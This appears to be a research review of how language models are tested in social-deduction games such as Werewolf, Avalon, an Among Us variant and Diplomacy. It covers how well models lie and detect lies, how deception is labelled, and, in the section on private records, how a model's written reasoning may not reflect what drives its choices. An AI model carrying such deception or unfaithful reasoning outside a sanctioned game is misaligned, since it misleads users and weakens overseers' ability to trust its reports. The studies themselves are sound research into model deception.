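The models differed more as the Duck.

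| Model playing the Duck | Games won | 95% interval | Kill chances used | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.2% | 23.3% to 42.2% | 70.8% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.8% | 17.8% to 38.9% | 61.4% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.3% | 6.7% to 20.0% | 59.1% | 19.8% |

Claude's low win rate could mean that it deceives badly, that it is reluctant to deceive, or that the harness suits it poorly. Reluctance is plausible, since several teams in the MINDGAMES competition found that their models avoided outright lies. But Claude killed and made false claims almost as often as GPT-5.5 did, so a general refusal to play the role doesn't explain why it won only half as many games. Claude might still have held back in subtler ways, for example by not trying hard to get an innocent player ejected.

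The false-claim rates may not reflect all of this restraint. A Duck's true-claim and false-claim rates should add up to nearly 100%, and they do when Claude plays the Duck against GPT-5.5 Geese. When Claude plays both sides, they add up to only 50%. Most likely, the Duck made no checkable claims in about half of those games, and the averages count such games as zero. The Duck may have stayed quiet because it was reluctant to lie, or because its prompt recommends mixing true information with omissions, which the checker does not count as lies.

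Yuan and colleagues also conclude that all three models lie crudely, because at most 2% of the models' false claims were "near misses". However, that category covers only claims about duration, such as saying "I was there the whole time" after a brief visit, so it excludes every other kind of clever lie. And because the other players can't see the log, a Duck can safely invent a visit to an empty room.

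The harness can greatly affect results. In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models play a version of Among Us in Minecraft, with two impostors against six crew members. With GPT-4.1-mini playing every role, changing only the crew's memory and planning modules lowered the impostors' win rate from 60% to 25%, over 48 games each. When impostors had only a first-person view, without a map of where everyone was, they killed nobody in ten games. They failed because they couldn't find their victims, so those results aren't evidence that the models couldn't deceive.

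General skill at the game matters too. Across 12 models, Ahn and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between win rates as impostor and as crew. In QUACK, though, Claude did about as well as the other models when playing the Geese, so general weakness is less likely to explain its results as the Duck.

Researchers could help separate the explanations by replaying saved positions. They could stop the game just before the Duck speaks and add a sentence saying that everyone has agreed to lying as part of the game. If Claude then did much better, reluctance to lie would be the likely cause of its earlier results. They could also ask Claude to write an alibi for another model's Duck. If the alibi worked, Claude would have the skill even if it did not use it in its own games. A third test would change how the harness presents the map and possible actions while keeping the instructions about lying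 the same. If Claude improved a lot, that would suggest the original harness suited it poorly.

*The Secret Agenda* (2025) describes a simpler test of whether a model is willing to lie, based on the board game Secret Hitler. A prepared transcript puts the model in the role of the Fascist leader when the other players demand to know which side it is on. It can tell the truth and probably lose, or lie and possibly win. The lie takes little skill, so a model that tells the truth is probably unwilling to lie, unless it has misunderstood the goal.

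### Who decides what counts as a lie

*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) relies on speakers to label their own deception. After each statement in an eight-player Werewolf game, the speaker privately records whether it was deceptive and, if so, whether it was an omission, distortion, misdirection or fabrication. The other players record whether they think it was deceptive and rate their suspicion from 0 to 1. The score for producing deception is the share of statements that speakers label deceptive, and the score for detecting it is how well listeners' judgements match those labels. A player can therefore do well on one score and badly on the other, which a win rate would not show.

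The idea is useful, but the results are hard to interpret. Agarwal and colleagues do not name the model they tested. They report that Werewolves deceived in 31% of their turns, but their table by role shows that Werewolves labelled 76% of statements deceptive (56 of 74). Villagers, who have no secret role to protect, labelled 71% deceptive (107 of 150). The agents seem to have counted caution and withheld information as deception, so the labels barely distinguish liars from honest players.

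The detection scores are also less impressive than they look. When listeners called a statement deceptive, they matched the speaker's label 71–73% of the time. But calling every statement deceptive would have done equally well, because about 72% of the statements they judged had that label. It would also have given an overall accuracy of about 72%, compared with the listeners' 52%.

*Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) labels statements by the speaker's role, so everything a mafia member says counts as a lie. GPT-4-Turbo reads the transcripts and guesses who the mafia were, and the paper treats fewer correct guesses as a sign of better deception. This method avoids self-reports, but it mislabels a mafia member's true remarks, and the score depends on how well GPT-4-Turbo can identify the mafia. Measures borrowed from research on human liars also need checking. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026),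 a study of Werewolf dialogue, notes that earlier work suggests such measures but does not validate them for language models.

Agarwal and colleagues start from the hypothesis that models' ability to deceive improves faster than their ability to detect deception. *The Traitors*, which ran each of three models ten times, supports this because GPT-4o was better at deceiving but also unusually easy to deceive. Later evidence is mixed. In the Minecraft study, good impostors were usually good crew members too, and *SocialGym* reports that some models did better at deceiving and others at detecting, even in the same game.

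### Giving agents explicit beliefs

Researchers can also record what an agent has reason to believe and compare it with what the agent does. In July 2026, Gao, Yang and colleagues did this with nine-player Werewolf in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, using a DeepSeek model for every player. The village side had a Seer, a Witch, a Hunter and three Villagers against three Werewolves.

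Separate software estimated, for each agent, how likely every other player was to hold each role. It used only events that the agent could see, and updated the estimates after claims, votes and deaths:

ln(new odds) = ln(old odds) + w × d × c

Here w is the weight of that kind of event, d is how the event bears on the role in question, and c is how credible the agent finds the source. For example, suppose an agent thinks a player is 30% likely to be a Werewolf, and w × d is 1 for a new accusation. The estimate rises to 49% if the accuser's credibility is 0.8, but only to 34% if it is 0.2. The researchers set the weights by hand.

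They then varied who received these estimates.

| Who received beliefs | Games | Village wins |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 200 | 20.5% |
| Village side only | 150 | 25.3% |
| Werewolves only | 150 | 31.3% |
| Everyone | 200 | 39.0% |

The two sets of 200 games used the same random seeds. With beliefs for everyone, 58 games changed from a Werewolf win to a village win and 21 changed the other way, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

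Why the village did better is much less clear. The top suspect was a real Werewolf 68.6% of the time when everyone had beliefs, but this figure includes the beliefs of Werewolves, who already know their partners. When only the village side had beliefs, the figure was 49.3%, compared with about 37.5% for a random guess. Agents also acted against their top suspect only about 21% of the time. Telling them more firmly to do so did not help. The village won 36.2% of 80 games, compared with 41.2% under the milder instruction, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

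The village won more often when only the Werewolves had beliefs than when nobody did, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. The extra text may have made the Werewolves play worse. Giving beliefs only to the Werewolves also seemed to help the village more than giving them only to the village side, but that difference could easily be chance.

One clear change was that the Witch used her single dose of poison to kill someone on her own side in only four games with beliefs, compared with 22 without them. Even if each avoided mistake had turned a defeat into a win, this would explain only 18 of the 37 extra wins.

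Another weakness of the comparison is that agents without beliefs still received a prompt written for agents with beliefs, which may have confused them. Gao and colleagues suggest testing one prompt that never mentions beliefs and another that contains shuffled beliefs. If shuffled beliefs helped just as much, the content of the beliefs could not explain the improvement.

Gao and colleagues also warn that technical failures can look like strategy. If the Witch's model times out, the harness may skip her action, and the village loses a chance to save or poison someone. If one Werewolf's model times out, the others can still choose a victim. An overloaded server could favour the Werewolves. Such failures did not cause the main result, because the games with beliefs for everyone had no model errors and the harness substituted a safe legal move in only 28 of 11,724 decisions.

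In *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (September 2026), Yang, Wu and colleagues asked models to state their own beliefs. A model took the place of a village player in a recorded game and rated the accuser and the accused from −3 (surely village) to +3 (surely Werewolf). It then read the accusation and reported how far each belief had changed. The researchers tested 40 configurations of open-weight models on 1,224 accusations.

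If the models trusted the accuser, their suspicion of the accused rose by an average of 0.94 points when a villager made the accusation and 0.96 when a Werewolf did. Yang and colleagues take this to mean that the models failed to consider that a trusted player may be lying. But the models could not see the accuser's role, and it can be reasonable to give two equally trusted players equal weight. To show a mistake, the researchers would have to compare the size of the increase with how often trusted accusers were right.

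A smaller test of six leading models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, gave better results. When a Werewolf directly accused another player, the models' suspicion of the accuser rose by 0.50 points and their suspicion of the accused fell slightly. They still tended to believe Werewolves they already trusted.

### Cicero's promises and moves

Researchers were comparing what players said with what they did before these Werewolf studies. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested whether Cicero's wins at Diplomacy came from negotiation or strategy.

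Cicero first played 180 games against itself. In each game, three of the seven copies could send messages and four could not. Depending on the game, the three sent ordinary messages, only messages about moves, or random messages from old games. Players gained 0.2 more supply centres (the territories that decide the game) with the better kind of real message than with random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia gained a player 2.8 centres. Messages therefore mattered very little among copies of Cicero, though they might matter more to people.

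The researchers then ran 24 games with two to four people in each and Cicero in the other seats. Cicero won 20 of them. It held 59% of the seats, so it would have won about 14 if all the players had been equally good.

Before each round of negotiation, the human players entered the moves they planned to make, and the researchers took Cicero's plans from its internal record. They counted an attempt at persuasion as successful if the other player made a suggested move that had not been in their plan. People persuaded other people in 21.1% of attempts, while Cicero persuaded people in 10.9%. Cicero still won far more than its share of games, which supports the view that its strength was mainly strategic.

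Wongkamjan and colleagues also compared promises with the moves that followed. They found broken promises in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5% of people's messages to each other. About half of the cases their software flagged were false positives, so this difference is uncertain. But players suspected Cicero of lying in 14.4% of its messages, twice the rate for messages from people. They knew they were playing against a program, which may have made them more suspicious.

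### When private records mislead

A model's private reasoning may not reflect what drives its choice. A Werewolf player might write three reasons for suspecting Emma and then vote for her because the previous two players did. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a review of deception by language models, cites a 2025 paper by Arcuschin and colleagues, "Chain-of-thought reasoning in the wild is not always faithful". In the belief audit, adding beliefs changed who won although agents seldom acted on their top suspect, which raises a similar doubt.

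Researchers could test this by editing the reasoning and replaying the vote. If they replace Emma's name with Raj's throughout and the model still votes for Emma, the written argument probably didn't decide the vote. They would also need to replay the vote without edits as a control.

Asking an agent about its beliefs can also change them. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may play differently when it has to assess its own honesty. Yang and colleagues showed each model its earlier rating before asking how much its belief had changed, which may have made the model less likely to revise it.

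Even an accurate record of beliefs does not show how a player should vote. A Werewolf may vote against its partner to look innocent, so Gao and colleagues do not treat every departure from an agent's beliefs as an error. In Ahn and colleagues' 192 games with different harnesses, a model that labelled the impostors' behaviour found 92 cases where an impostor turned on its partner and 24 where an impostor voted differently from what it had said. Villagers may also hide their opinions by voting with the group, as players in Game Arena often did.

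Secret trial votes, like those in Werewolf Arena, would reveal some of these hidden opinions. But a careful Werewolf might lie in these votes too, unless it knew that no other player could see its vote.

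## Tests against human play and tests of single skills

In most of the games so far, every player was a language model, so the results mainly compare models with each other. Researchers can compare models with people by asking models what they would do in positions from human games, or by having models and people play together. They can also test a single skill outside the game, such as working out who is on which side.

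### Questions from televised Werewolf

*Beyond Survival*, from October 2025, uses more than 80 games from *Panda Kill*, a television programme on which people play Werewolf. It tests whether a model would make the same choices as the most valuable player (MVP) on the winning side.

1. Annotators marked a decisive moment, such as a bold claim or a speech that turned the vote.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a question from the MVP's point of view, using the rules, public events and earlier speeches.
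3. Annotators described in general terms what the MVP said or did next, and this became the correct answer.
4. Gemini wrote eight wrong answers, which people then checked. Some would suit a slightly different position, for example one in which a player had another role. Others follow from a typical mistake, such as trusting a player for being friendly.

In the published example, Player 7 is a Werewolf posing as the Guard. Three of the nine surviving players are Werewolves. Under these rules, a Werewolf can "self-bomb", revealing itself and ending the day at once. Player 7's special role also lets it kill twice a night after the other Werewolves are gone. The correct answer is to hint that Player 4, a fellow Werewolf, should self-bomb now, and to point out the two players with special powers as targets. The MVP did this with a taunt, telling the village that real Werewolves would be blowing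 themselves up one after another. The wrong answers include splitting the vote between two players and moving it to an uninvolved player for a day.

This example tests reading as much as planning, because the context includes Player 7's speech, which already contains the hint. The prompts also leave out hidden roles. The human player knew their own role and their partners, but a model has to infer these from clues such as the question's mention of "the pack".

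Two further tests use the same games. In one, the model votes, and its vote counts as correct if it matches the MVP's. In the other, it names the players it thinks are on the opposing side. The table shows eight of the 15 models.

| Model | Speech questions | Same vote as the MVP | Opponents identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.0% | 73.3% | 56.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.4% | 64.2% | 43.4% |
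| GPT-5 | 60.3% | 61.8% | 61.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 60.3% | 53.9% | 53.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 60.2% | 78.2% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.6% | 48.5% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 48.8% | 55.2% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5 nano | 31.7% | 36.4% | 49.6% |

Eight of the 15 models answered fewer than half of the speech questions correctly. GPT-5 nano scored 31.7%, well above the 11% expected from guessing among nine options, though the researchers describe its score as close to random.

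They also conclude that models persuade fluently but struggle with deception and with weighing alternatives. The scores support most of this. Average accuracy across all 15 models was 62% on persuasive statements, 59% on strategic judgement, 46% on deception and 45% on weighing alternatives. But accuracy was lowest on inferring roles, at 44%, so the models' difficulties may start with working out which role each player has.

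The voting results are much less certain than the speech results. All 15 voting scores match what a test of 33 votes, each attempted five times, could produce. Repeating a vote shows how consistent a model is but adds no new positions. With 33 votes, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's 78.2% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and its lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro amounts to fewer than two votes.

Gemini 2.5 Pro leads by 11 points on the speech questions, but it also wrote the questions and the wrong answers. It may find its own wrong answers easier to rule out. A second set written by another company's model would show how much of the lead remains.

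The researchers also tested whether the errors came from misunderstanding the rules or from being misled by other players' speeches. A short reminder of the rules raised GPT-5 nano's speech score only from 31.7% to 33.5% and made almost no difference to GPT-5. Replacing the other players' speeches with neutral summaries raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's average on the two decision tests from 49.6% to 52.9%, but lowered its speech score from 57.6% to 54.9%. A player's wording can mislead a model, but it also contains clues that a summary removes. Neither change came close to fixing the errors, so most of the difficulty seems to be in the inference itself.

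### When a good move differs from the human one

A model that disagrees with the MVP may still have found a good move. The MVP's side may have won despite a poor decision, and choosing examples from winners favours gambles that paid off. If a bluff wins half the time, the test includes it only when it wins, and a model that prudently declines it gets no credit.

Strong players also differ in style. *InMind* (2025), which uses the hidden-role game Avalon, builds a profile of one person's strategy from games they observed, then tests whether a model can apply that style to games they played. A model can do badly on this test and still play well in its own style.

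A human baseline would show how much this matters for *Beyond Survival*. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 72% would be close to expert level if other experts, given the same questions, chose the MVP's answer 75% of the time, but far below it if they did so 95% of the time. The study compares models only with the MVPs, so its scores can rank models by how closely they follow those players but can't show how far they are from good play.

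The test of identifying opponents avoids this objection because it compares the model's answer with a recorded fact, as do the checks on players' claims in the previous section. The ranking also differs. DeepSeek-R1 came second on the speech questions but 12th on identifying opponents, behind even GPT-5 nano, which was last on the speech questions. Evidently, a model can choose what a winning player would say without being able to identify its opponents accurately.

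### Separating skills in Avalon

Several recent studies use Avalon to test such skills one at a time. In the game, a Good majority and an Evil minority go on quests. Players vote on who goes on each quest, and those chosen secretly help it succeed or sabotage it. The Evil players know each other and may let a quest succeed to keep their cover. In the full game, a Good player called Merlin also knows who is Evil but has to hide it. If Good completes enough quests, an Evil player called the Assassin can still win the game for Evil by identifying Merlin.

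*AVCORP* (2026) uses a simplified version with three Good and two Evil players, in which every proposed team gets enough votes to go. It follows one player, the Investigator, and breaks each round of reasoning into parts:

- how strongly the Investigator suspects someone
- what the Investigator believes about that player
- for strong suspicions, what the Investigator thinks the other player believes
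- what the Investigator says
- whom the Investigator concludes is Evil

Such a record can show where the reasoning went wrong, while a full game would show only that the round was lost. For example, an Investigator might correctly suspect Dana but wrongly assume that Dana hasn't noticed, and then reveal its suspicion.

*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) separates three abilities: inferring hidden sides from a finished transcript, updating those beliefs as the game goes on, and using them to win. To study the third, it looks at the Assassin, whose success depends heavily on naming Merlin. This is a sensible choice because reading the other players better should help an Assassin directly, whereas a Good player who reads people well still has to persuade the others.

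The researchers trained Qwen, GLM and DeepSeek models to infer players' hidden sides, and all three improved. Training on the outcomes of whole games gave noisier results. Final outcomes may hide progress in one skill when winning also depends on several others.

Even a test of a single skill needs a carefully chosen score. In early Avalon runs, training made DeepSeek better at detecting Evil players but less accurate on Good ones. With three Good and two Evil players, a model that calls everybody Evil finds every Evil player but is right about only two of the five. The researchers therefore switched to rewarding overall accuracy. That score is also flawed, because a model that calls everybody Good gets 60%.

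### Testing theory of mind in a dialogue game

Psychologists often test theory of mind with the story of Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. Asked where Sally will look for the marble, a child who understands that her belief is now false will say the basket. Language models can answer many such questions, but Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Sally-Anne* that the models may have been trained on similar ones.

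Their alternative is a dialogue game for two models that have different information. The models must independently choose the same answer. They can do this by picking a Schelling point, an answer that each can predict the other will choose because it stands out. Remembering the Sally–Anne story doesn't help much, because the right choice depends on what information the partner has.

However, both players are language models and may tend to pick the same answers. A model that coordinates well with another model might still predict a person's answers poorly.

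The two players in this game also want the same thing, whereas in Werewolf and Avalon the other player may be trying to create a false belief. Mittal added a Jester, who wants to be voted out, and showed that a third side makes the problem even harder.

### Moving beliefs into a separate program

When a language model tracks beliefs poorly, another program can do it instead. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2026) presents an Avalon agent in which a probabilistic model infers who is Evil, while the language model interprets what players say and talks to them.

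An invented example shows the kind of calculation such a program can do. Ana is a Good player in a game with Ben, Cleo, Dev and Eli, two of whom are Evil. There are six possible Evil pairs, so at first each of the other four players has a 50% chance of being Evil. In this example, an Evil player on a quest sabotages it 80% of the time, independently of any partner.

Ben and Cleo go on the first quest, and it returns one sabotage card. Ana multiplies the probability of each possible Evil pair by the chance that the pair would produce this result. If exactly one of Ben and Cleo is Evil, the chance is 0.8. If both are, the chance that exactly one of them plays a sabotage card is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. If neither is, the chance is zero. Ana then rescales the six numbers to add up to 1, and repeats the process after Ben and Dev go on a second quest with the same result.

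| Chance of being Evil | Ben | Cleo | Dev | Eli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the quests | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After the first quest | 55% | 55% | 45% | 45% |
| After the second quest | 64% | 50% | 50% | 36% |

A program counts each quest exactly once. It also keeps Ben's probability consistent with everyone else's, so the four probabilities always add up to two, the number of Evil players. A language model working in text can get any of this wrong, especially after a long discussion in which people have argued for other conclusions. But the program's results depend on its assumptions. If Evil players usually let early quests succeed, the 80% figure is wrong, and the resulting probabilities will be misleading even though the arithmetic is correct.

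In games with people, the agent won 67% of the time. Players rated it more highly than both agents based on reasoning models and their human teammates. Rahimirad and colleagues call it the first language agent to defeat human players in a controlled study. The claim presumably applies only to hidden-role games, since Cicero had already beaten people at Diplomacy.

The 67% measures a team's success as well as the agent's, and one side of the game may have an advantage. The ratings may also partly reflect the results, because people tend to think well of a teammate they have just won with. Even so, the agent was clearly an acceptable partner for people, which can't be learned from games between models.

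The combined system produced this result, so it is weak evidence that the language model itself had a good theory of mind. The largest reasoning models played well without a separate probabilistic model of beliefs, but they needed a lot of computation for each decision. Smaller models trained to imitate them were fast enough for live play but did much worse. With the probabilistic model, the agent competed with much larger models. Small language models therefore seem able to hold the conversation but not to keep track of the evidence.

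A test with shuffled probabilities would show how much of the Avalon agent's success depends on the content of those probabilities, as with the Werewolf agents in Gao and colleagues' belief audit.

### CaM-Wolf's games with people

In *CaM-Wolf*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the language model's own reasoning. They also let people speak to the agents on video. One part of the system transcribes a person's speech and describes their gestures and expressions, and another presents the agent as a talking avatar.

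The agent reasons with Qwen2.5-72B, a model from 2024, and must cite evidence for each guess about a player's role. During training, a correct guess earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. To test whether the evidence behind a correct guess mattered, a smaller model removes one cited observation from the game log and guesses again. If the answer stays the same, the observation is assumed to be irrelevant and the agent loses a share of a point. If removing an uncited observation changes the answer, the agent loses half a point for leaving it out.

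For instance, suppose the agent correctly calls Raj a Werewolf because Raj defended a known Werewolf and changed his story. If only the first observation affects the answer, the guess earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points. But if either observation alone is enough to convince the agent, removing one doesn't change the answer, and the guess earns 0 points even though both observations are good evidence.

The training raised the Qwen model's win rate against GPT-4o agents in a seven-player version of Werewolf from 18% to 38% as the village and from 70% to 82% as the Werewolves. Each figure comes from 50 games.

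The trained agents still weren't good at identifying roles. After the second day's discussion, they named 32.6% of the other players' roles correctly, compared with 22.4% for agents without the training. A villager who knew which six roles remained and assigned them at random would average 27.8%. The trained agents may therefore have won more by speaking and voting better, without a much clearer idea of each player's role.

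Sixteen volunteers then played five games each. Ten had played Werewolf before, four knew only the rules, and two were new to it. Every game had one person and four agents chosen at random from five designs.

| Player | Win rate | Average votes received per game | Votes received from the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 45.2% | 0.31 | – |
| ReAct | 20.0% | 3.45 | 0.88 |
| ReCon | 22.7% | 3.09 | 0.65 |
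| SLA | 38.8% | 2.23 | 0.39 |
| LSPO | 42.9% | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| CaM-Wolf | 46.8% | 0.21 | 0.05 |

If the designs appeared equally often, each played about 64 times, which gives CaM-Wolf's win rate a margin of error of about 12 points. CaM-Wolf did better than ReAct and ReCon, but there were too few games to tell whether it was better or worse than SLA, LSPO or the volunteers. The win rates also don't measure how well the agents play against people, because each game had only one person, who was often on the agent's side, and most of the agent's opponents were other agents.

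The low number of votes against CaM-Wolf suggests that other players trusted it, but the reported counts seem slightly inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues say that an agent could receive at most one vote per game from the human player. If the five designs appeared equally often, the averages in the table imply that each human player cast about 1.6 votes per game. Some designs may have appeared more often than others, or the column may measure something slightly different from its description.

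The volunteers ranked three ways of communicating, rather than the agents themselves: text in both directions, video from the person with text replies, and video in both directions. The volunteers preferred video in both directions, especially for naturalness and engagement. The ranking is useful to game designers, but it doesn't measure how well the agents play, because people can enjoy talking to an avatar that plays badly.

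### Cheap questions and scarce games

A test with 1,000 questions can measure a model's accuracy to within about 3 percentage points, and it can give every model the same positions. The 80 games in CaM-Wolf's human study would measure a win rate to within about 11 points, or less precisely if some volunteers were much better than others. A question can also test a single skill, while a game with people tests reasoning, speaking and the interface at once.

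But a multiple-choice question doesn't test whether a model can carry out the plan it chooses. Player 7's taunt was a good move only because a fellow Werewolf could understand it and the village might not. In the multiple-choice version, a model gets full marks for choosing the plan, even if its own hint would have been obvious to everybody. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, similarly criticise tests in which a model reads a story and answers multiple-choice questions as an outsider, and they evaluate models in interaction instead.

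People also adapt between games. A volunteer who notices that an agent believes anyone who claims to be the Seer can exploit this in the next game, but five games against a changing mix of agents give volunteers little chance to learn such habits. The published win rates may therefore overstate the strength of agents with weaknesses that regular opponents would find.

Researchers could combine the two approaches by starting live games from the positions used in the questions. The model would have to make its own speech, and human players would respond to it. A few dozen such games could show whether models that choose the right answer can also carry it out.

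## Whether game scores predict other abilities

Researchers care about a model's Werewolf results mainly because they might show how well it plans, negotiates or judges people in other settings. The easiest way to check this is to see whether models that do well in one game also do well in another.

### Chess, poker and Werewolf

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tested models that were current in February 2026. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first in both chess and Werewolf but lost money at poker, where GPT-5.2 won the most.

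| Model | Chess rating | Chess rating, varied openings | Poker result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1325 | 1253 | −15 (−19 to −11) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1297 | 1263 | +6 (0 to 12) |
| o3 | 1009 | 934 | +30 (22 to 38) |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | 889 | +47 (40 to 54) |
| Grok 4 | 773 | 739 | +27 (15 to 39) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 632 | 635 | −19 (−27 to −10) |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | 484 | −95 (−103 to −87) |
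| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | 252 | +18 (12 to 24) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | 228 | +13 (6 to 20) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 122 | 102 | – |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | 0 | −10 (−18 to −2) |

The poker results are in big blinds (the larger compulsory bet) won per 100 hands. Each player starts every hand with 100 big blinds, so GPT-5.2 won almost half a starting stack every 100 hands. GPT-5 mini did worse than a player who always folded, who would lose at most 75 big blinds per 100 hands because the compulsory bets average 0.75 big blinds per hand.

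Lucky cards can hide differences in skill, so each pair of models played 10,000 deals twice, swapping cards and seats the second time. If one model holds aces against kings, its opponent gets the same advantage in the replay. The 45 pairs played 900,000 hands in all. Some luck remains because the models may bet differently the second time.

For the ten models that played both chess and poker, the rank correlation between the two games is only about 0.16, close to no relationship. For the eight models that also played Werewolf, the correlation is about 0.62 between chess and Werewolf and 0.21 between poker and Werewolf. The correlation between poker and Werewolf is surprisingly low, since both involve bluffing and hidden information. All these estimates are rough because so few models were compared. Even with ten models, the true correlation between chess and poker could be anywhere from about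 −0.5 to 0.7.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview seems to have lost at poker by playing too cautiously. When it acted first, it raised with 53% of its hands, compared with 92% for GPT-5.2. When it had posted the big blind and the opponent raised, it folded 44% of the time, while GPT-5.2 folded 8% of the time. With only two players, this gives away many small pots. But raising often isn't enough to win, since GPT-5 mini raised with 98% of its hands when it acted first and lost the most.

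### What the chess openings show about memory

When the models chose their own chess openings, they all favoured the Sicilian Defence. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues therefore ran a second tournament in which each game began from one of 20 popular openings, with one move already made by each side. Only the two Gemini models swapped places in the ranking, and they were too close to rank reliably in either tournament.

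The ranking therefore doesn't depend on how well each model knows one particular opening, such as the Sicilian. But the 20 openings are also common in published games, so this test, like the retries, can't rule out memorization. A chess engine's assessment of the positions is better evidence. The models were roughly level early in the game, and the stronger ones pulled ahead in the middle, when positions are more likely to be new.

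A model can learn typical plans and tactics from published chess games without becoming better at planning in general. Researchers have to test the model in other games to learn whether its planning carries over.

### Agreement with other tests

*SocialGym* (August 2026) compares ten models in 22 social games. The models are GPT-5 mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and seven open-weight models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The games fall into five families: simple choice games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, economic games, bluffing games, hidden-role games, and games about alliances.

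The smallest Qwen3 model came last overall but first in three games. In one of them, a sheriff decides whether to inspect merchants' bags or accept bribes. Accepting a bribe usually earns the sheriff more gold than inspecting the bag, but it helps a smuggler even more. GPT-5 mini inspected 20% of the bags that came with a bribe, while the small Qwen3 model inspected 84%. A weaker model can evidently beat a generally stronger one when it has a simple habit that happens to suit the rules.

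The families also ranked the models differently. For example, Gemma-3-4B came third in the bluffing games, and the much larger Gemma-3-27B came last. The hidden-role and alliance rankings were the most similar, with a correlation of 0.88, but that figure is probably too high. When the researchers split the data into random halves, the alliance rankings from the two halves had a correlation of only 0.55. With so much noise, the correlation with another family should rarely exceed about 0.8, even if both families test the same skill.

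The researchers also compared the game ratings with outside tests, most of which use fixed questions.

| Outside test | Correlation with hidden-role games | Correlation with simple choice games |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge and reasoning) | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| GPQA (general knowledge and reasoning) | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| ToMBench (theory of mind) | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| FANToM (theory of mind) | 0.87 | 0.47 |
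| ConfAIde (privacy) | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| PrivacyLens (privacy) | 0.32 | 0.04 |

With ten models, a correlation below about 0.65 could easily be due to chance. Even the 0.90 correlation has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 0.98, so these results can't show that hidden-role games depend more on theory of mind than on general knowledge. Larger models also tend to do better on most tests, which can make two tests correlate even if they share no particular skill. Comparing many models of similar general ability would be more informative.

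Winning was a poor predictor of privacy scores, but keeping secrets during a game was a better one. In Spyfall, all players except a spy know a secret location and try not to reveal it. The rate at which models avoided naming the location had a correlation of 0.65 with PrivacyLens scores and 0.91 with FANToM scores. To predict a particular kind of behaviour, researchers may therefore do better to measure it in the game log than to use the win rate.

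*SocialGym* also had a language model judge the games. The judge's average scores ranked the models almost exactly as the game ratings did (correlation 0.98), and within a game it agreed with the result in 92.5% of comparisons between two players, counting ties as half. This supports using game results without a judge, but it isn't strong evidence that the results measure social skill, since a judge that reads the whole game can often see who won.

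### Training on some games and testing on others

He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether learning one game improves play in another, which a correlation can't show. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, they trained Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, on Werewolf, Undercover and Insider, then tested it on those games and on Spyfall, Resistance and Chameleon. In all six, a hidden minority plays against a majority.

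The model first learned to imitate stronger models, using their turns from 292 games they had won. It then learned from the results of its own games, in which it played one seat, frozen copies of the earlier model filled the rest of its team, and Gemma-3-27B played the other side. The program ran each starting position eight times and made the model more likely to repeat what it had done in the more successful games. This took about 52,000 games over 180 rounds.

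| Qwen3-4B's wins against Gemma-3-27B | Three training games | Three other games |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| With a playbook written by GPT-5 | 41.7% | 42.8% |
| After imitation | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| After 180 rounds of learning from results | 81.1% | 54.4% |
| After 240 rounds | 85.6% | 44.7% |

Imitation helped only in the games it covered, while learning from results also helped in the others. But the rise from 39% to 54% is larger than a typical run would produce. He and colleagues reported the version that did best on the three other games. When they repeated the training, the model won only 38.1% of those games after 180 rounds. Ten lighter runs, which used half as many games per round and stopped after 240 rounds, averaged 45.8%. That is about six points better than imitation alone, compared with a gain of 18 points in the training games, so only about a third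 of the improvement transferred.

The improvement also depended on the opponent and the role. Against Qwen3.8-27B, which the model had never played, learning from results raised its win rate on the majority side from 40.8% to 57.2%. On the hidden side, its win rate rose from 51.9% to 74.4% against Gemma but stayed at 37.5% against Qwen, so the model had apparently learned how to fool Gemma specifically.

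Some winning habits don't look much like social intelligence. In one game of Werewolf, the Seer said that two players were pushing to target Shirley. The other villagers, including Shirley, repeated the accusation word for word, so Shirley referred to herself by name. All four then voted together and removed a Werewolf.

Some evidence suggests that playing games can improve a model's other abilities. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained a Qwen3-4B model by having it play against itself at tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. Its average on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. It was a base model, which has had little training in answering questions, so part of the gain may come from giving answers in a more usable form. But training by imitating expert play helped less on all eight tests, so better formatting may not explain the whole gain.

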